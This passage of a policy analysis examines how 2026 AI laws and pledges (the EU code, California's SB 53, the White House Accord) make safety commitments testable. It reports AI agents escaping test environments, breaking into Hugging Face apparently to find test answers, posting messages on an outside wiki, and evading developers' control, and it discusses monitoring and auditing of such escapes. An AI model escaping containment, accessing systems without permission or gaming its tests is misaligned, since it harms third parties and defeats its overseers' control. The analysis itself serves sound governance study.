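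The recipients of the other questions became known later. The August round mostly excluded companies already in close contact with the AI Office. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission asked about incidents over the summer in which AI agents from both American companies escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

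As of early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps within the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Where the exact wording has not helped

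One of OpenAI's incident reports shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a reporting deadline when they can't see the dates. In September 2026 the company confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report, but a spokesperson declined to say when. According to press accounts that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the public confirmation.

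Only the AI Office knows whether the report arrived late. It is also unclear which deadline applied. The five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and posting messages on someone else's wiki may or may not be one, so the limit is exact only for incidents that clearly qualify.

A bigger dispute concerns the law's scope. The Act exempts research, and the attacks happened while the companies were testing models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. More exact wording in the code could not have settled this, because a voluntary code can describe how to meet a duty but can't extend it to new cases.

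It is also unclear whether the AI Office can verify what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. One of those groups, Pour Demain, had earlier found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. These groups favour strict regulation, but their concern follows from the code's design, because if only the AI Office can see the evidence, nobody else will notice when it lacks the staff to review it.

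### What the digital omnibus changed

In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it easier to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date of their enforcement, but it removed one way the code could have become law. The Commission can no longer approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, and can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

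The European Commission can still impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. Because a weak code could lead to binding rules for everyone, companies that dislike regulation have reason to keep the code just good enough to remain voluntary.

The same law also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built on their developer's own model, such as a company's own chatbot, and the power to inspect premises as part of that supervision.

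The amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act that covers uses such as screening job applicants. These rules were due to apply in August 2026. Most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to explain the rules were late. Lawmakers had passed broad wording in this part of the Act too, and left the details for later.

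### How much the code owed to the law

The European case is good evidence that broad wording can be made exact later. Within a year of the Act's entry into force, the code had defined "without undue delay" as a number of days and set out a procedure, with named exceptions, for meeting an evaluation duty. Most of the leading Western developers accepted the code.

The European code is much weaker evidence that loose voluntary pledges become testable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the White House commitments, which covered several of the same subjects but never gained deadlines. These companies accepted deadlines counted in days once they faced legal duties whether or not they signed, and once the Commission could write the rules itself if the code failed. Independent experts drafted the European code, unlike the White House commitments, which may explain part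 of the difference. But the experts were drafting a code because the Act called for one, and the August deadline gave everyone a reason to stop negotiating.

The European disinformation code also became more specific as legislation approached, so the pattern isn't unique to AI. Neither case shows what companies would have agreed to if they hadn't expected a law.

The legal duty had less effect on the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. Even with fines, a deadline and a regulator in place, the drafters left that decision to each company. They may have had good reasons, since there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, and a badly chosen limit could be worse than none. The Act does provide one way to settle the matter case by case. Before ordering a company to reduce a risk, the Commission can open a structured dialogue and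 make the commitments the company offers binding. Commitments about a single model, made under threat of an order, could be more exact than anything in the code. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any such commitments.

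## 2025 to 2026: American state laws that hold companies to their own documents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. They write most of its content themselves, but the state can fine them for not following it. By contrast, a company that signs the European code and misses one of its deadlines hasn't necessarily broken the law.

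### From best practice to duty

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and it has begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk.

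The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing the risks of using models internally. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

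In the bill's findings, California's lawmakers describe frameworks as a practice that major developers had already adopted voluntarily, and object that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Turning this practice into law is a clear case of hardening, and it also fits one prediction of the displacement account, that a law which follows a voluntary code will require little that companies hadn't already promised. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary on the legislation tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted text does not. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a previous AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and signed this one only after lawmakers had softened it to overcome industry opposition.

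Several of the other duties are easy to test:

| Duty under SB 53 | Deadline | Who can see whether the company complied |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | Anyone |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Within 30 days | Anyone |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials |
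| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The authority that receives the report |
| Send summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | State officials |
| Follow the framework | Whatever the framework specifies | Mostly people inside the company |

The first of these duties would have settled most of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published 22 days after opening the model to the public. SB 53 doesn't count giving outsiders a model primarily for development or evaluation as deployment, so a company could still try to call an early release a test, though that would be hard to argue for a product anyone can use.

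Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The AI law does give outsiders one new source of evidence about the framework, because it bars companies from retaliating against employees who manage these risks and report a violation to the attorney general. An employee could report, for example, that a company had broken a promise about access to model weights, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

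Developers with less than $500 million in revenue have some of these duties too, such as reporting incidents. But the penalty clause names only large developers.

### What lawmakers took from Seoul

Most of SB 53's ten topics would be familiar to a company that signed the Seoul commitments, but the wording differs in ways that affect how easily compliance can be tested.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | A company's framework | SB 53 |
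|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | "Severe risks" | OpenAI: "severe harm" | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Thresholds | The level at which a risk becomes "intolerable" | OpenAI: "meaningful" help to novices with a known biological threat | "Thresholds used by the large frontier developer" |
| Stopping | No development or release if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Anthropic since February 2026: free to pause, but not bound to | The company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" |
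| Changes | Allowed if the company explains them publicly | Anthropic published reasons for dropping its promise to pause | Allowed if the company publishes a justification within 30 days |

California made the definition of harm far more exact. An incident that injures 20 people falls outside it unless the property damage is enormous, whereas readers could disagree about whether the same incident was "severe". But the definition only determines which dangers a company's framework has to discuss. It doesn't limit how likely the company may let those dangers become, and SB 53 doesn't forbid the company to release a model that could cause such harm if its framework permits the release.

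The law has no equivalent of the promise to stop, the firmest in the Seoul text. A company that has put such a promise in its framework must keep it, but only until it changes the framework. It could also loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version, and publish the change and its reasons up to a month later. A court might refuse to accept a change that nobody outside the company had seen, but the law doesn't settle the question.

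### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

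Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California had dropped its audit requirement.

Audits would help most with promises that are specific but that outsiders can't see being kept. For example, an auditor can read the access logs to check a rule that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights. But to check a promise of "appropriate" security, the auditor has to supply a standard or accept the company's. Responsible Care's outside certifiers had the same problem with the chemical industry's goals.

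### The price of an exact promise

Making a company liable for its own document gives it a reason to write a less exact one. In a simple model, the fine it can expect is

expected fine = number of breaches × chance of proving each × fine per breach

Suppose two companies each release 40 model updates a year and run their break-in test late on three of them. The first promised to run the test between 14 and 30 days before every release. Anyone with the dates can show that it broke this promise, so the chance of proving each breach might be 90%. At the maximum fine of $1 million per breach, its expected fine is 3 × 0.9 × $1 million, or $2.7 million. The second promised "appropriate testing". A late test may still be appropriate, so the chance of proving each breach might be 5% and the expected fine $150,000. The exact promise makes the first company's expected fine 18 times as large for the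 same conduct.

Before SB 53, the first company would have risked only embarrassment. A law meant to hold companies to their promises can therefore lead them to make weaker ones. It may also discourage them from going beyond the required topics, since they could be fined for breaking any extra promise.

The effect may be small because a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, while European fines for breaching the AI Act's duties can reach 3%. A developer is unlikely to redesign its safety policy to avoid a $1 million fine, but the fine also gives it little reason to follow the policy.

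Vague wording is risky for companies too. After a serious accident, state lawyers can argue that "appropriate" testing would have caught the problem, and a judge or jury will decide with hindsight. A company that promised a particular test and ran it has a much stronger defense. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend exact wording for steps the company is certain to take and loose wording for everything else. Such frameworks could contain more testable commitments while requiring less effort from companies.

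### Specific claims and puffery

Advertisers have long had a similar incentive. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, but courts generally make an exception for puffery, meaning general boasting that no reasonable customer would rely on. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite television company's promise of "crystal clear" digital video as puffery. The company's claims that customers would get 50 channels and a seven-day programme schedule were not puffery, because they were statements of fact that could be false.

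Courts have applied similar reasoning to companies' ethics codes. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, left for violating a code of conduct he had publicly promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because it considered such a code inherently aspirational. The case involved investors rather than consumers, but courts would probably treat most of the AI principles of 2016 to 2022 the same way.

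An AI company that calls its models "safe and beneficial" therefore takes little legal risk. A company that tells customers it tests every model on a network with no route to the internet has made a factual claim, and may be liable if the network does have one. But courts consider context, so even a general assurance such as "we monitor our models closely" could mislead if the company knew that its monitoring had failed.

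SB 53 has its own rule against "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law doesn't mention puffery, but the practical result may be much the same, since a vague statement is hard to prove false.

### Did frameworks become looser after January 2026?

Anthropic provides the best comparison of before and after SB 53. Eight weeks after the law took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause and put most of the stricter demands into non-binding recommendations. A lawyer trying to limit liability under the law might have arranged the documents this way, keeping the ambitious parts out of the binding text.

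But the same revision also added figures and examples to some thresholds, and the new Risk Reports contain numbered claims that could expose Anthropic to liability under the rule against misleading statements. Anthropic also blamed competition, not liability, for the change to the pause.

Companies were loosening their promises before the law applied. Google deleted its list of excluded uses in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals that April, five months before California enacted SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED. The companies could have been anticipating the law, since Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, but competition explains the earlier changes at least as well.

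A proper test would compare companies that SB 53 covers with similar ones that it doesn't. That comparison is difficult because the law covers almost every leading Western developer, and several of the developers it doesn't cover never published a framework. The incentive is real, but there isn't good evidence yet that it has changed what companies write.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under the company's framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

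Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way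 to measure autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had scored higher than any other model on tests of completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

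The last point is persuasive, because a framework hardly constrains a model's release if the company can decide what the framework means on release day. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had interpreted its framework or changed it. Only a material change would have required a revised framework and a published justification within 30 days.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, so it could protect OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public about its compliance, but not against a charge of failing to follow its framework. The second charge would depend on what the disputed passage means, and only a court could give a binding answer. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

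The ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence, but it also led to the accusation. If the framework had said that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and had named a test for that autonomy, there would have been little to dispute. That wording would also have required less of OpenAI, so the company could remove the ambiguity by writing the lenient reading into the framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets".

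### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED. Three of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

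KQED reads this exception as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That isn't certain, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The fourth definition might have applied if the models had deceived OpenAI and the escape had shown a large enough increase in risk. The precise parts of the definition clearly excluded the incident, so the state could have based an argument only on the vague part. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought more work remained.

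On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit's central allegation is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

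Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. In case OpenAI argues that the agents acted alone, the group also cites a California law about AI, though not SB 53. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, also in force since January, prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

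A private group couldn't have sued for SB 53's penalties. More importantly, a claim of unauthorised access doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised, so a vaguer framework wouldn't help the company in this case.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November the state itself sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the unfair competition law and the public nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. California could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices.

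The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He says these statements were misleading because, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

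"Robust" monitoring sounds like puffery, and OpenAI may well argue that it is. The assurance about test environments is closer to a factual claim. Even if no one can define exactly how secure a test environment should be, hundreds of agents got out of this one. The charge about internal policies resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but it could cover unpublished policies, which outsiders couldn't have checked.

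The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for. It also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but consumer law penalties can add up when a company repeats a claim to many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. Ordinary consumer law may therefore be a bigger financial risk than SB 53 for a company that makes specific public claims about safety.

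OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him describing "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. This defends OpenAI's conduct after the attack but doesn't answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading.

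The state disputes the claim of transparency too. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power has had trouble getting the evidence needed to check a company's promises.

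Four advocacy groups took another approach that month by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk, including a passage from Anthropic's securities filing about harm that may be too large for insurers to cover, and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent a catastrophe. If such claims succeed, companies will have a reason to be less candid about danger as well as less specific about safeguards.

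### Ways to correct the incentive

The most direct remedy is to require more specific content. SB 53 already prescribes topics, so lawmakers could also require certain facts under each one, such as the baseline for a capability threshold, the test that shows whether a model has reached it, and who makes the decision. A company could still set a lenient threshold, but it couldn't avoid liability by leaving the threshold undefined. Tests for dangerous abilities change quickly, so lawmakers could require companies to name a test but let them choose which one, to avoid fixing a bad test in law.

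Audits would help if auditors could rule on a framework's meaning before a release. An auditor who had read OpenAI's framework in January could have asked whether the extra safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would score. The company shouldn't be able to replace an auditor whose ruling it dislikes, or it will have an incentive to choose a lenient auditor instead of writing a loose framework.

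Regulators could also publish standard wording, as the European AI Office did with its template for summaries of training data. California has no equivalent body for frameworks. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes to a few definitions, and the Office of Emergency Services handles incident reports, but neither is responsible for explaining what makes a good threshold.

Lawmakers could make ambiguity less useful to companies by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Under such a rule, OpenAI's argument that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If applied too strictly, the rule might lead companies to write short documents with little to interpret, so it would work best alongside minimum content requirements.

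In August, OpenAI proposed a different change, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and quoted an expert's view that the request might also hinder its competitors. The proposal addresses a gap that the July attack exposed, but it wouldn't make companies' promises about their models more exact.

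These remedies would matter less if companies also had safety duties that didn't depend on their own documents. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI over harms from ChatGPT under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices, and the computer crime claim in California doesn't depend on any framework. If courts accept such claims, a company will be liable for some of the damage its models cause, however little it promised. A company that had followed a precise framework could then use it as evidence that it had taken care.

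## September to December 2026: new pledges and the first deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under the agreement, the companies would police themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer specifically to machines far more intelligent than people.

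The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published a list of steps, nearly the same as those in the accord, that the same companies had agreed to take by the end of December or the end of January.

### Four layers in under 400 words

The accord has fewer than 400 words and only four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies training and deploying frontier models "should" establish four layers of controls and audits. "Should" usually signals advice, and the G7 used it throughout its code. But Mascellino adds that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they become law, so it is fair to treat them as promises.

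Nothing in the accord is mandatory, but some press reports made it sound stricter than it is. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes most of the text, says the document "mandates" the four layers.

The table scores the September text on the elements of a testable commitment, leaving out who acts, because that is always the company.

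| Layer | Act | Cases | Threshold | Deadline | Judge and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Partly | Partly | "Robust" | No | Internal team and outside auditor, nothing public |
| Internal team | Partly | Yes | Set by the company | No | Board committee, nothing public |
| Outside auditor | Yes | Yes | Set by the company | No | Board committee, nothing public |
| Board committee | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

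The controls are supposed to monitor models during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" makes these three areas examples, so it is unclear whether monitoring only them would be enough. All six signatories had already published safety frameworks, and several are more specific. For example, xAI's framework has a limit of 1 harmful answer in 20.

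The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the accord's firmest clause, and Mascellino links it to a series of incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic, one of the three, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering such an intrusion because the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did.

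Even so, the clause can be read two ways. Either any such intrusion breaks the promise, or the companies promised only to have controls against such intrusions, and an intrusion shows only that the controls failed. A company that had an intrusion would prefer the second reading. The word "unintended" is easier to apply. OpenAI meant its models to hack during the July test, but not to hack Hugging Face.

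The companies also agreed to "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The 2023 White House commitments used nearly the same phrase about trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to invent a test for it. The accord doesn't specify what powers the team should have, and the most important is the power to delay a release when executives want to go ahead. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, OpenAI already had employees who saw the danger but lacked the power to do anything about it.

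The outside auditor is the main advance on the 2023 commitments, under which nobody had the job of judging the companies. However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If one company designs its monitoring to catch half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it catches half, its controls are operating as intended. If a second company aims to catch 99% and catches 95%, its controls are much better, but it could get the worse report because it missed its own target.

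Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, and the accord's wording supports this. The chemical industry's outside certifiers had the same difficulty with goals that companies set for themselves.

Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. OpenAI had little to change, since a board committee already oversaw its safety decisions. The accord doesn't define "independent", which could mean directors who don't work for the company or, more strictly, directors with no financial stake in it.

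### What the December dates added

The dates come from a meeting between the companies and a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do. The last column of the table shows what someone outside the company could check.

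| Date | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether one exists, if the company or the auditor discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the company announced them in time |
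| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have independent directors meet to discuss compliance, though companies only "aim" to do this | Almost nothing |

On a second scoring, three of the four layers gain a deadline. The controls also gain some public evidence, because announcing a roadmap makes it public. The other scores don't change.

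The promise to announce a roadmap is now the easiest to test, because anyone can check on 1 January which of the six companies have done it. But the White House set no date by which the planned controls must work, so each company will choose that date in its timeline. Much as with the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, outsiders can check whether the document appeared on time but have no agreed basis for judging whether its contents are good enough.

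Hiring an auditor is also a definite act, and "hire" is firmer than the September wording, under which companies would "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, which could mean almost any kind of cooperation. But the deadline came only 28 days after the White House published it, which left little time to choose someone to examine the controls on very complicated software. Companies that already work with outside evaluators may just extend an existing contract.

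The board meeting would be among the easiest commitments to make exact, since a meeting either takes place by a certain date or doesn't. But the companies promised only to "aim" to hold it by 31 January, so a company that holds no meeting can say that it tried and couldn't schedule one.

The commitment to form a team also changed in substance. In September the team was to check that the controls worked and that problems got fixed. In December, at least in Stan's summary, it was to monitor model safety. Every one of these companies probably had employees doing that already, so they could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group.

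### What is still open

The December list doesn't settle which dangers the companies must monitor. The January standards could, but each company sets its own, so "minimum" may mean very different things at Anthropic and SpaceX.

The accord also leaves open what makes an auditor independent. A company chooses its auditor, and presumably pays it and can replace it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, and that a credible audit market would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. The writer has an interest in this, since such rules would favour established auditing firms, but the point is still a good one. Without a minimum standard, an auditor who spends two weeks on a review can charge far less than one who spends three months, and both satisfy the accord.

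Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December and still be discussing the scope of the work the following summer. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the companies don't have to publish the findings, so the public might know that a company has an auditor without learning that the auditor had serious concerns.

Companies face no penalty for missing a date, and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse of AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most obvious reason to look into broken public promises because it brings cases against companies that deceive consumers. State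 consumer law may matter more here. If a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, that would be a false statement of fact, which is much harder to excuse as puffery than a claim to have "robust" controls.

An invented version of the auditing commitment shows how little wording would fill most of these gaps:

> By 30 June 2027, an auditor that has earned nothing else from the company in the past three years will stage 100 attempts by the company's models to leave a test environment. Within 30 days it will publish how many attempts the controls stopped. The company will not run further hacking tests until the controls stop at least 99 of 100.

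The figure of 99 is arbitrary, and an expert might prefer a different test. The companies could reasonably have said in September that nobody yet knew the right number. That wouldn't explain leaving out a completion date, a rule on the auditor's other income or a promise to publish, because none of these depends on unsettled science.

### The case for starting small

The signatories described the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start", according to Duball. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used similar words, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". By contrast, Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as "mission accomplished" and credited Trump's leadership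 with getting the companies to accept responsibility for AI safety.

Londono (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation. He sees the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

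Trump gave a practical reason for self-policing, telling reporters that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for somebody to come and get into them. Companies certainly know their own models best, and critics of the European AI Office doubt that it has enough staff to check what developers tell it. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the accord's reliance on outside auditors. They can't do their job if outsiders can't understand the models, and if outsiders can, a regulator could hire the same people.

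A better argument for the accord is that Meta and xAI signed it. Meta had refused to sign the European code, and xAI had accepted only one of its three chapters. Neither had submitted a report under the G7 code by late November. Yet both agreed in September to have an outside auditor, and in December to hire one by a fixed date. Loose wording probably helped to bring them in, as the theory of signing first and specifying later predicts. But Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the accord's six signatories.

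Critics mostly want more than voluntary promises. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, goes further. He told NPR, as quoted by Duball, that "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers are the only way to reduce the risks. Adding a regulator to the four layers could address the Atlantic Council's objection, but Pascal's would remain even if every company met every date, because well-audited companies would still be racing one another.

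### A standards body

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and an industry standards body is under discussion. Such a body could do the most useful work the accord leaves undone by defining "robust" for particular kinds of control, writing a common test for agents that try to escape, and deciding how much other business an auditor may do with a company it examines. Auditors could then judge controls against a shared standard rather than the company's own intentions.

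There are reasons to expect less. Several of the companies have belonged to the same industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, for years. In 2025 four members, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, still used different baselines in their safety frameworks to measure the danger of biological weapons. Regular meetings evidently don't produce common thresholds on their own. Unless someone outside the group has a say, the members are also likely to agree on a standard that the least careful of them can already meet.

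Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary codes work better with a regulator behind them. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, relied on meetings without penalties, while the more successful nuclear institute could turn to a federal regulator. The Atlantic Council in effect recommends a similar arrangement for AI companies. The Super Intelligence Force might conceivably act as the regulator, since it has already persuaded six companies to accept deadlines. It would need the power to act when a company misses one, but the accord does not grant that power and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements.

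### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House published its dates, another set of AI principles came out in London. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts talks on international affairs, then arranged the confidential discussions that led to the principles. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes the ten principles as values for human-centred AI.

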